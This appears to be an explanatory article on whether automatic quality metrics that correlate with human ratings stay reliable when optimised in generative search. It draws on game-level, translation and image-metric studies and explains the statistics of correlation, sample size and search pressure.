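# Whether metrics that correlate with human ratings are safe to optimise in generative search

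## Metrics, human ratings and generative search

In generative search, a program produces many candidate artefacts (such as game levels, translations, images or speech clips), scores each one with an automatic quality metric, and keeps those that score highest. The metric replaces human judges, who are too slow and expensive to look at every candidate. Researchers usually justify this by showing that the metric's scores correlate with human ratings on a sample of artefacts. Whether that correlation also justifies maximising the metric is a separate question.

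A designer of levels for a platform game like Super Mario Bros. might vary the number, width and spread of the gaps while leaving the coins and enemies alone. Players compare pairs of levels and say which is more fun. A small neural network learns to predict their answers from the gap features, and its scores agree well with players' answers on a fresh set of levels. The designer then uses the network as the fitness function of an evolutionary search, which is the quantity the search maximises, and ships the top-scoring levels. Georgia Tech's *Procedural Content Generation* (2019), a set of lecture slides, describes nearly this procedure as a thought experiment and lists as a benefit that the trained network already is the fitness function. But the players judged only levels that existed before the search began, and nobody has yet played the levels it found.

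### What a metric is

A metric is any automatic procedure that takes an artefact and returns a number for its quality. Papers also call it a proxy or an evaluation function. The simplest kind is a hand-written formula over features of the artefact, such as the placement of bases and resources on a strategy-game map. Such formulas are quick to compute, but a word like "fun" has no agreed definition. *The search-based approach*, Togelius and Shaker's textbook chapter on evolving game content, describes researchers who chose very different measures. One group took players' average speed on a racing track as a sign that the track suited them, while others looked for alternation between segments of varying challenge.

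A second kind of metric uses simulation, in which an agent plays the level and a program computes a score from what happened. If the designer wants to know whether anyone can finish the level, the agent should be as good as possible at reaching the end. If she wants to predict enjoyment, it should play like a person. For this reason, one project that Togelius and Shaker describe trained neural networks to drive like human players and then used them to score racing tracks.

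Reward models learn from examples to predict human ratings or comparisons. The network in the opening case is a tiny reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used large ones, built from GPT-3 language models by adding an output that returns a single number. More recently, developers have also used general-purpose language models as judges. They give the model the artefact with written instructions and take the score from its reply, without collecting any ratings for training.

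### How people rate artefacts

Human ratings depend on how researchers ask for them. Players can score a level on a scale, rank several levels, or choose between two. The Georgia Tech slides use the choice between two, and also let players answer that the levels are equally fun or that neither is. Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, in *Evaluating content generators*, recommend ranking over rating because studies of questionnaires found that ratings produce less agreement between raters, more inconsistency and stronger effects of the order in which people see things. Noise in the ratings limits how well even a perfect metric could correlate with them.

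Researchers can also infer quality from behaviour. A player who stays stuck at one point of a map for several minutes is probably frustrated, and a weapon that players keep using is probably a good one. Shaker and colleagues point out that the second inference relies heavily on the assumption that use indicates quality. There is no single accepted evaluation protocol. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (2024) covered 86 publications on new level generators and reported no known earlier survey of evaluation methods in the field.

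Human preferences may miss what a designer cares about. For example, a player can enjoy a level in an educational game but learn nothing from it. This problem is separate from whether a metric keeps tracking those preferences when a search optimises it.

### Correlation coefficients

Three coefficients turn up in these studies. Each runs from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 to 1 (perfect agreement).

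Pearson's coefficient measures how closely a plot of ratings against metric scores follows a straight line. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*, a guide to handling numerical data, gives temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit as an example of such a relation. Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of raw values, so it equals 1 whenever ratings always rise with metric scores, even if the plot is curved. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of artefacts that the metric and the raters order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

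Suppose a metric and a panel of players score five levels:

| Level | Metric score | Mean player rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 4 |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.63, with level E's score of 10 well off the trend of the other levels. Spearman's is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.90, which would please most researchers, because only D and E differ in rank, by one place each. Kendall's is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80, because nine of the ten pairs agree and one disagrees.

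### Three forms of search

**Best-of-N** is the simplest search method. The program draws N artefacts from a generator, scores each with the metric and returns the highest-scoring one. The generator does not change, and N = 1 means no search. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

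**Evolutionary search** is the usual choice for game content, and Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues (2011), in *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation*, proposed the name for the field that applies it there. A typical run goes like this:

1. Create a population of, say, 100 levels, at random or by hand. The program stores each level as a list of numbers from which it can build the playable version.
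2. Score every level with the metric.
3. Selection: delete the 50 levels with the lowest scores.
4. Crossover: pair up survivors and splice part of one list onto part of the other to make 50 offspring.
5. Mutation: make small random changes to the offspring, for example by adding a little noise to each number.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when a level scores high enough, progress stalls or the allotted generations run out.

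Some versions skip crossover and only mutate copies of the survivors. A hundred generations require 10,000 evaluations, too many for a panel of players to rate, which is the practical reason for using a metric. Each generation starts from the winners of the previous one, and Togelius and Shaker stress that the process works even when every member of the first population is very bad. A long run can therefore reach levels that the starting procedure would almost never have produced.

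**Training a generator against the metric** changes the generator itself, which is usually a neural network. The network produces a batch of artefacts, the metric scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The cycle repeats with the adjusted network. After training, the developer can generate a single artefact with no more computation than before and still get a high score. This kind of training is the standard way to tune language models with a reward model.

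### KL divergence as a measure of search pressure

Best-of-4 and best-of-10,000 are both searches, but they apply very different amounts of search pressure, meaning how far the search moves the output away from what the generator produces unaided. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(y) for the probability that the generator alone produces artefact y, and q(y) for the probability that generator and search together return it. Then

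KL(q‖p) = the average of ln( q(y) / p(y) ) over artefacts y drawn from q.

The divergence is zero when search changes nothing, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. If a program redraws until it gets an artefact from a subset that makes up one in 64 of the generator's outputs, the divergence is ln 64, or about 4.2 nats.

Best-of-64 is slightly less strict than that, because its winner need not come from the top 1/64 of all possible outputs. Its value follows in a few steps. Replace each artefact's metric score by its percentile u, so that an ordinary draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of N such draws has probability density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u, and that last average works out at −1/N. Hence

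KL of best-of-N = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.19 nats at N = 2, about 3.2 at N = 64 and about 5.9 at N = 1,000. Doubling N never adds more than 0.69 nats, so strong optimisation with this method requires a very large N. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes an N of around 60,000.

The derivation assumes that the generator practically never produces the same artefact twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general an upper bound. Their example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. The difference hardly matters for long texts, but it could be large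 for a level generator with three whole-number settings. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to a wider class of generators, including ones with continuous outputs, such as image diffusion models.

Developers often train a generator to maximise the average metric score minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. The ideal solution multiplies each p(y) by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the generator close to the original, but as β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the artefacts with the highest scores.

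KL divergence measures the amount of optimisation well within one method but poorly across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against using it to compare the two. A generator can change a lot in ways unrelated to the metric, which raises the divergence but not the score, while a small, well-aimed change can raise the score with little divergence. Evolutionary search has no comparably simple formula for KL divergence, so optimisation has to be measured by the number of generations or evaluations.

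### What "safe" means

A metric is defined here as safe to optimise if, at the search pressure actually used, people rate the selected artefacts at least as highly as those the same generator produces without search, and if human-rated quality does not fall as the pressure rises to that level. The second condition catches searches that have gone past their best point. For example, if players like best-of-16 levels most, and like best-of-1,000 levels less but still more than unsearched ones, best-of-1,000 search meets the first condition but not the second. Gao and colleagues call the general phenomenon overoptimisation, in which the metric keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to track declines.

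Under this definition, safety depends on the combination of metric, generator, search method and optimisation pressure, so the same metric can be safe at N = 4 and unsafe at N = 10,000. The definition does not ensure that a metric is useful, which a designer also wants. A metric that returned random numbers would count as safe under best-of-N, because the winner would be an ordinary draw from the generator.

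A correlation study supports a weaker claim, that the metric ranks a fixed sample of artefacts much as people do. Among the five levels above, a search that keeps the top scorer returns E, although players preferred D. If players had instead disagreed with the metric only about the order of A and B, Spearman's coefficient would still be 0.90 and Kendall's still 0.80, but the search would have returned the players' favourite. The rank coefficients count a mistake at the bottom of the list the same as a mistake at the top, but only a mistake at the top changes what the search returns.

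With a realistic generator, the rated sample may contain almost none of the artefacts that search would select. A best-of-64 winner sits, on average, at about the 98.5th percentile of the generator's output by metric score, and a sample of 50 rated levels will on average include fewer than one above that point. Evolution and training can go further and produce artefacts that no sample of ordinary output would include.

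The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control the outcome. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law is about genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when someone collected the data, so confirming that a correlation is real does not remove the worry. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, recast the law as a statement about measures and targets, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the familiar wording in 1997, in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In those settings the regularity fails because people change what they do. A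 level generator has no such motives, so any failure has to come from which artefacts the search selects. The adage also gives a designer no way to tell whether best-of-4 is already too much or best-of-60,000 is still fine.

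## What correlation studies of generated content have found

Published correlations between metrics and human ratings range from about zero to 0.99. Much of that spread comes from which artefacts the researchers compared and how they averaged the scores, so two metrics with the same coefficient can differ greatly in how useful they are to a search. For example, two studies of game levels by overlapping teams tested some of the same metrics and found very different correlations.

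### Two studies of Mario levels

*An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels* (Mariño, Reis and Lelis, 2015) compared players' ratings with common metrics for levels of Infinite Mario Bros., a Super Mario Bros. clone that many researchers use to test level generators. Each of 37 people played one level from each of four generators, 148 levels in all, and rated each level's enjoyment, visual aesthetics and difficulty on a seven-point scale right after playing it. The researchers scored the same levels with metrics including leniency, linearity and density. Leniency adds points for power-ups and subtracts them for enemies, gaps and cannons, so a low score should mean a hard level. Linearity measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line, and density measures how many hills are stacked at the same point.

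Mariño and colleagues found that none of the metrics correlated with enjoyment. Linearity correlated with visual aesthetics at 0.18, and leniency with difficulty at 0.20. Average scores for whole generators were also misleading. Two of the generators scored almost the same on every metric, yet players enjoyed the levels from one of them significantly more. Those two generators also had much harsher leniency scores than the others, but players reported no significant difference in difficulty. Mariño and colleagues concluded that the metrics are fine for quick checks during design but cannot replace a user study. They also point out that none of the metrics was designed to measure enjoyment.

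Two of the same researchers then joined a larger effort to find better metrics. Summerville, Mariño and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Mario*, tested 89 metrics, 85 of them new, on small levels about a tenth as long as a normal one. Volunteers had played 1,437 of these levels and given 2,715 evaluations. The best single metrics did far better than those of 2015:

| Quality rated | Best metric | Metric with ratings | Two raters with each other | One rater with own earlier ratings |
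|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Visual aesthetics | Presence and position of power-ups | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Summerville and colleagues write that they want metrics that could serve as "evaluation heuristics or fitness functions" for level generators, without replacing user studies. Their data do not test that use, because nobody ran a search with the metrics and gave the resulting levels to players.

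They also note that every level came from one generator, whose difficulty setting controls how many enemies it places. Difficulty in these levels may therefore come mostly from enemies, and the figure could be much lower than 0.72 for a generator that made levels hard with wide gaps. Even within the data, the statistical model that combined the metrics put one level near the top of the difficulty scale because of a dense cluster of enemies, but a player who jumped over the whole group rated it 2 out of 7.

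### Noisy ratings and the human ceiling

The fourth column of the table comes from two volunteers who had rated 453 levels in common. Summerville and colleagues treat the correlation between their ratings as an empirical upper bound for any metric. On that view, the number of enemies predicts enjoyment nearly as well as any metric could, with a correlation of 0.42 against an upper bound of 0.45.

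The bound is too low, though. Suppose each rating equals the level's real quality plus a random error, and that different raters' errors are independent. If two raters correlate at ρ, a metric that measured real quality perfectly would correlate with either of them at √ρ, because only the rating would contain error. For enjoyment, this gives √0.45, or about 0.67, which is well above 0.42.

By the same reasoning, dividing the observed correlation by √ρ estimates what it would be with error-free ratings, which is about 0.80 for difficulty, 0.63 for enjoyment and 0.37 for aesthetics. These estimates are rough because the formula is meant for Pearson's coefficient and the study used Spearman's, two volunteers may not be typical, and some levels had the median of several ratings, which is less noisy than one person's score. Still, noise in the ratings makes a metric look worse than it is, while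 comparing the metric's correlation with the agreement between two people makes the metric look closer to human performance than it is.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the second effect in language models used as judges. In one test, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labelled each item, and they agreed with each other at 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that corrects for chance. The majority label from the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, agreed with the human majority label at 0.72, so the model appeared to be as good as a person.

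They then split the items by how much people had disagreed. On the 16% with the most disagreement, people agreed with each other at 0.04 and the judge agreed with their majority at 0.37. On the 58% where all five people gave the same label, the judge agreed with them at only 0.83. The human figure for that group is 1.00 by definition, so it is more informative that the judge contradicted a unanimous panel on 11% of the items.

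Elangovan and colleagues ran a simulation in which even random labels seemed to compare well with human ones when people disagreed on enough of the items. They also distinguished random human errors, which change when someone repeats the labelling, from a machine's systematic errors. Claude's repeated labels agreed at about 0.96, so asking it to label the items again would have removed few of its mistakes.

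### The same metric on different artefacts

Leniency correlated with difficulty at 0.20 in the first Mario study and 0.53 in the second, although the formula for leniency was nearly the same. One likely cause is range restriction, in which a correlation shrinks because the artefacts in the sample differ little from one another. In the first study, from 2015, the researchers tuned their generators by hand to produce levels of similar difficulty, to keep the comparison fair. The levels in the second, from 2017, came from runs at many difficulty settings. The studies also differed in the length and number of levels, so range restriction may not explain the whole gap.

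A metric's correlation with ratings can be much weaker among the highest-scoring levels than over all levels. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.72 over all levels, the correlation is about 0.53 in the top-scoring half, 0.39 in the top tenth and 0.31 in the top hundredth. In this model, a higher score still means a better level on average. But the top levels have similar scores, while their ratings vary nearly as widely as they do over all levels, so the metric is a weak guide for the choice a search has to make among them.

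The best-documented case is machine translation, where the annual WMT conference collects human scores for competing systems and checks how well automatic metrics match them. In 2019, metrics that compare a translation with a human reference translation typically had correlations above 0.8. But in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation dropped as the organisers removed the weaker systems, and it approached zero or went negative when only the best four remained.

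Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the data and blamed much of this drop on small samples. They calculated correlations for each group of four neighbouring systems in the ranking, from the worst to the best. For German–English, the correlation of BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Similar swings occurred at every level of quality. The data therefore show that metrics are a poor guide to differences within any small group of similar systems, but do not establish that they fail on good translations in particular. The paper also cites earlier work on single sentences by Fomicheva and Specia, which found that metrics were better at distinguishing among good translations than among bad ones.

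They consider outliers a more serious problem. A system much worse than the rest is easy to spot, and a metric that spots it can get a high Pearson correlation without ranking the others at all. The researchers removed systems whose human scores lay far from the median and calculated the correlations again:

| Metric and language pair | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
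| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM, English–German | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU, English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU, Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 compares a translation with the original text instead of a reference, and ESIM is a trained neural network. All three metrics appear to correlate very well with human scores when all 22 English–German systems are included. Without the two outliers, ESIM still correlates with human scores, but YiSi-2 does not correlate at all. In the last row, by contrast, an outlier had hidden a good correlation. A designer who only wants to filter out very bad output could rely on the first column, but the second is more relevant to a search among decent candidates.

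Changing the game can affect a metric's correlations as much as changing the sample. In *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022) proposed a difficulty metric meant to work in any game. It uses the planning algorithm A* to search for a way through the level, then divides the number of states explored off the best path by the number of reachable states. They compared the metric with leniency, not with human ratings. Over about 4,000 mazes the correlation was −0.17, which is weak but negative as expected, since lenient levels should be easy. Over about 2,500 Mario levels they found no significant correlation.

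It is unclear which metric was wrong. Leniency has no natural meaning in a maze, so Beukman and colleagues had to invent a version based on dead ends. When they generated mazes at five labelled levels of difficulty, the A* metric roughly followed the labels at the easy end, but the leniency metric scored harder mazes as more lenient. Agreement with an older metric is poor evidence when nobody has checked that metric against human ratings in the same game.

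### Averages over systems and scores for single artefacts

The translation figures above are system-level correlations. The researchers average the metric scores and the human scores for each system's outputs, then correlate these averages across systems. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) contrasts this with item-level correlation, where researchers correlate the two scores across different summaries of the same document, then average the coefficients over documents. Best-of-N chooses between individual outputs of one generator, so it depends on the item-level correlation.

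A metric's correlation with quality can be much higher over systems than over single outputs, because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose a tenth of the variance in quality lies between systems and the rest between outputs of the same system, and that a metric gives each output its true quality plus a random error with nine times the variance of quality. Over single outputs, the metric correlates with quality at 0.32. Over systems, with 1,000 outputs averaged for each, the correlation is 0.96. Someone could rely on this metric to tell which of two translation systems is better, but it would be much less reliable for picking one translation out of 64.

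Even a system-level correlation can overstate how well a metric ranks the systems people use it to compare. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. In the papers they surveyed, a new system typically beat the previous best by 0.5 ROUGE points on a standard news dataset. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE's ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The usual coefficient is higher because it also counts easy pairs, where one system is plainly worse. Mathur and colleagues similarly found that a BLEU gain of one or two points, the size most papers report, matched a real improvement in human scores only about half the time.

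### Metrics that agree with each other

In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) examined how much using several metrics could help when one is weak. They used 270,000 scores from nine datasets of dialogue, image descriptions, summaries and translations, and measured how often two ways of scoring ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders, which would happen half the time by chance.

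On average, two automatic metrics disagreed on 20% of pairs, and two human criteria, such as readability and faithfulness to the content, on 16%. A metric and a human criterion disagreed on 35%, which corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of 0.30. This is the opposite of what one would expect, because researchers had selected the metrics for their agreement with people and had designed many of the human criteria to capture separate qualities. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the human criteria agree because good systems tend to be good in every respect.

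Colombo and colleagues trained a model to predict human judgements from all their metrics at once, ranging from BLEU and ROUGE to early neural ones such as BERTScore. On unseen data, the model's predictions rarely correlated with human judgements above 0.4. Newer metrics added little to older ones, apparently because they capture much the same properties. Mathur and colleagues had noticed a related pattern in translation, where any one of five metrics shared more than half of its wrong decisions with the other four. The analysis by Colombo and colleagues predates the use of large language models as judges.

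There is reason not to accept agreement between two automatic judges as validation. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a benchmark for generated scientific figures, reports this kind of agreement. GPT-4o and a Gemini model scored 46 images, and their scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63, depending on which quality they were judging. The paper presents this only as a sign of reliability and leaves the comparison with human experts to future work.

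### Image metrics and model judges since 2025

Image generation now has many metrics trained on human preferences. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 12 metrics with human scores for 2,400 images. The scores reflect how well each image matches its prompt, in eight categories such as colour, counting and spatial relations. These are some of the Spearman coefficients:

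| Metric | Colour | Texture | Counting | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

DA Score and VQAScore use a model that takes the image as input and answers questions about the prompt. ImageReward was trained on human rankings of images. CLIPScore, the most widely used of the five, measures the similarity between image and text in a shared numerical representation. Aesthetic Score ignores the prompt, so its low correlations here are expected. No metric led in every category, and none had a correlation above 0.43 for the three-dimensional arrangement of objects.

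These figures are item-level, so they are closer than the translation results to what a search needs. However, the images came from older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which often got prompts wrong. If newer generators make fewer of these mistakes, range restriction would tend to lower the coefficients on their output. Kasaei and colleagues also found that question-based metrics often give scores close to the maximum of 1. If many candidates get nearly the same top score, best-of-N has little basis for choosing between them.

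Developers already search with some of these metrics. Kasaei and colleagues describe one method that uses ImageReward for best-of-N selection and another that trains the generator to raise its ImageReward score. *CARINOX* (2025) presents a correlation analysis on the same benchmark as a test of the reward models' reliability, then uses reward scores to select the best image.

Specialised metrics sometimes beat general-purpose models. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), GPT-4o came closest to human judgements among the general models, but four trained metrics, including ImageReward and VQAScore, outperformed GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pixtral at judging overall quality. Models were most accurate at judging whether the requested objects were present and consistently less accurate on style, visual flaws and aesthetics. These general models all date from 2024, and newer ones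 may well do better.

*MARBLE* (2026), which describes a method for training image generators on several rewards, includes a user study in which people rated image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. The researchers correlated each metric with both kinds of rating and concluded that no single metric is enough to describe quality as people see it. They do not claim that the user study's results are statistically significant.

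### How often researchers check

*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, of which 102 evaluated a system that generates text. Automatic metrics appeared in 98 papers, human evaluation in 59, and both in 53. Only a small minority discussed how the two sets of results related, even informally.

The survey counted 634 uses of a metric, and for 77% of them the paper gave no reason for the choice. In about 10%, the reason was that earlier work had used the same metric. In five cases the authors said the metric correlates with human judgement, generally relying on previous work for the claim. BLEU and ROUGE were still the most common metrics. The survey covers evaluation and not search, so it does not show how often developers check a metric before they optimise it. But a developer who takes a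 popular metric from the literature should not assume that someone has validated it for their task.

### Ratings collected before the search

The levels rated in *Understanding Mario* contain between 0 and 15 enemies. A search that maximises the number of enemies would exceed that range almost at once, and the data cannot show how much players would enjoy a level with 60. Summerville and colleagues cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which enjoyment peaks at a moderate level of challenge. If that is right, enjoyment must start to fall at some number of enemies, but the coefficient of 0.42 does not show where.

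A search can also change one feature without changing others that were correlated with it in the sample. In the Mario data, levels with enemies spread further apart horizontally tended to be rated harder, with a correlation of 0.50, but they also tended to have more enemies. Once the statistical model accounted for the number of enemies, a wider spread predicted a slightly easier level. A designer who tried to make levels harder by having a search maximise spread with the number of enemies fixed might therefore get easier ones.

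The mismatch can also make a useful metric look bad. Summerville and colleagues calculated an asymmetry score, which is zero for a perfectly symmetrical level, and found that players preferred the look of less symmetrical levels, with a correlation of 0.19. Someone relying on this correlation alone would have searched for asymmetrical levels. Yet Mariño and Lelis had earlier built a system that searches for symmetrical levels, and people found its output visually pleasing. The correlation arose because the score rises with the number of objects, and players disliked nearly empty levels. The earlier system only compared arrangements of the same objects, so it could not lower the score by emptying the level.

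*MARBLE* is a partial exception, since people rated images from a generator trained on rewards. But its coefficients pool images from all the methods in the user study, so they cannot show whether a metric became less accurate as training went on. Testing this would require collecting new ratings at several stages of the search and comparing them with ratings of ordinary output from the same generator.

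## How many rated artefacts separate a real correlation from chance

Every correlation in these studies comes from a sample, and another sample would have given a different number. The difference can be large when there are few data points. In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) recalculated the correlation between two psychological questionnaire scales each time another person filled them in. It was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. Studies of generated content sometimes have fewer than 20 data points, especially when each point is a whole generator.

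### Seventy correlations from ten generators

*Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) used entries from a yearly competition for programs that build a settlement on unfamiliar Minecraft terrain. Judges walk through each program's settlements on three maps and give scores from 0 to 10 for adaptability to the terrain, functionality, narrative (how well the place suggests a history) and aesthetics.

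Hervé and Salge tested ten of the 18 generators entered in the competition by 2020, leaving out two that had scored zero and six that did not fit their software. They ran the ten at the same 20 locations, although two crashed before finishing. They averaged 14 metrics over each generator's settlements and compared the averages with the mean scores from 8 to 11 judges. Some of the metrics were versions of the linearity and density measures used for Mario levels. Others measured the share of a generator's placed blocks that were of a certain kind, such as beds or chests.

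With 14 metrics and five human scores (the four categories and their average), there were 70 Spearman correlations, each based on ten points. Five had a p-value below 0.01:

| Metric | Human score | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional blocks | Functionality | 0.85 | 0.002 |
| Functional blocks | Overall | 0.84 | 0.002 |
| Food blocks | Overall | 0.82 | 0.004 |
| Food blocks | Functionality | 0.81 | 0.005 |
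| Number of block types | Narrative | 0.81 | 0.005 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the metric and the score were unrelated. If all 70 pairs were unrelated, an average of 70 × 0.01 = 0.7 p-values would fall below 0.01. Five is well above that average, and if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce five or more in fewer than one study in a thousand.

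The tests are far from independent, though. Generators that place many functional blocks also tend to place many food blocks (correlation 0.78), and the overall score correlates with functionality at 0.87. The first four rows of the table are therefore nearly a single result, and one coincidence among ten generators could have produced all four.

The usual safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/70, or about 0.0007, and none of the five results meets it. Hervé and Salge call their result relatively weak for this reason and warn of "a possibility for chance results".

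The Bonferroni correction is strict when tests overlap as much as these do, so a metric can fail it and still be useful. The link between functional blocks and functionality is the most credible, because Hervé and Salge designed that metric to capture that score. If they had planned it as their only test, a p-value of 0.002 would have been good evidence that some correlation exists, but not a measure of its strength.

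### Confidence intervals

The standard way to find the range of plausible values is a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. For a correlation of r = 0.85 and n = 10 generators, it works like this:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which gives 1.256. On this scale, sampling error has roughly a normal distribution.
2. Calculate the standard error, 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√7 = 0.378.
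3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.515 to 1.997.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1). The 95% confidence interval is 0.47 to 0.96.

This version assumes Pearson's coefficient and normally distributed data. For Spearman's coefficient, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2). The interval then runs from 0.37 to 0.97, so the metric could be mediocre or nearly perfect.

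By contrast, the best metric for visual aesthetics in the larger Mario study had a correlation of only 0.23, but on 1,437 levels, which gives a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.28. The correlation is almost nine standard errors from zero on Fisher's scale, so it would easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 89 metrics and all three qualities that Summerville and colleagues studied. It is also weak, since squaring it shows that the metric accounts for about 5% of the variance in the ratings.

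That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the ratings came from 125 playing sessions and one person's ratings tend to be similar. Even if each session counted as a single observation, the interval would be 0.06 to 0.39, which still excludes zero. The correlation of 0.23 is much better established than the correlation of 0.85.

A correlation can be statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. Schönbrodt and Perugini give the example of a correlation of 0.40 among 25 people, which is significant at p = 0.047. Its 90% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65, and a designer would make opposite decisions about the metric at the two ends of that range.

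### Planning the sample size

A study's power is the probability that it will find a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For a correlation at the 5% significance level, the number of artefacts needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3,

where z is Fisher's transformation of the true correlation.

| True correlation | Artefacts for 80% power | 95% interval if the sample shows exactly this correlation |
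|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.16 to 0.73 |

The last column shows that a sample large enough to detect a correlation can be much too small to measure it precisely. A study of 29 levels will probably detect a true correlation of 0.5, but readers could not tell from the result whether the metric was poor or quite good. With ten generators, a study has 80% power only if the true correlation is at least 0.79, and its power is about 31% if the true correlation is 0.5.

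Schönbrodt and Perugini used simulations to find how large a sample must be before its correlation settles near the true value. They drew 100,000 samples from each of several populations with known correlations and increased each sample from 20 cases to 1,000. They then recorded the size after which each sample's correlation stayed within about 0.1 of the true value. When the true correlation was 0.1, 80% of samples had settled by 252 cases. The same share had settled by 212 cases when it was 0.3 and by 65 when it was 0.7. They recommend around 250 cases for typical psychological research, where correlations average about 0.2.

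The original program had a misplaced parenthesis, so it measured the tolerance of 0.1 in plain correlation units instead of on the Fisher scale the paper described. Schönbrodt's corrected code (nicebread, *corEvol*) gives results on both scales. On Fisher's scale, the required sample is about 260 cases whatever the true correlation, so the advice hardly changes.

Power also matters when a designer compares searched levels with unsearched ones directly. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed 117 human-rated comparisons between text-generating systems, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people had rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Card and colleagues then simulated experiments, using the variation between raters and between items in several large datasets. With three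 raters and 100 items, a study under typical conditions had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale.

A non-significant difference in ratings is not enough to show that a search is safe. Suppose three people rate 100 levels from a search and 100 ordinary ones on a seven-point scale, and the difference is not significant. The search could still have lowered quality by half a point or more. To support a claim of safety, the designer would need to report the confidence interval for the difference and show that it excludes any drop large enough to matter.

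### Trying many metrics and keeping the best

If a designer tests 14 independent metrics that are unrelated to quality, the chance that at least one will correlate significantly with ratings at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. With 89 metrics, it is 99%. With ten rated artefacts, the strongest correlation among 14 such metrics will typically be about 0.63, positive or negative. It drops to about 0.20 with 100 artefacts and 0.06 with 1,000.

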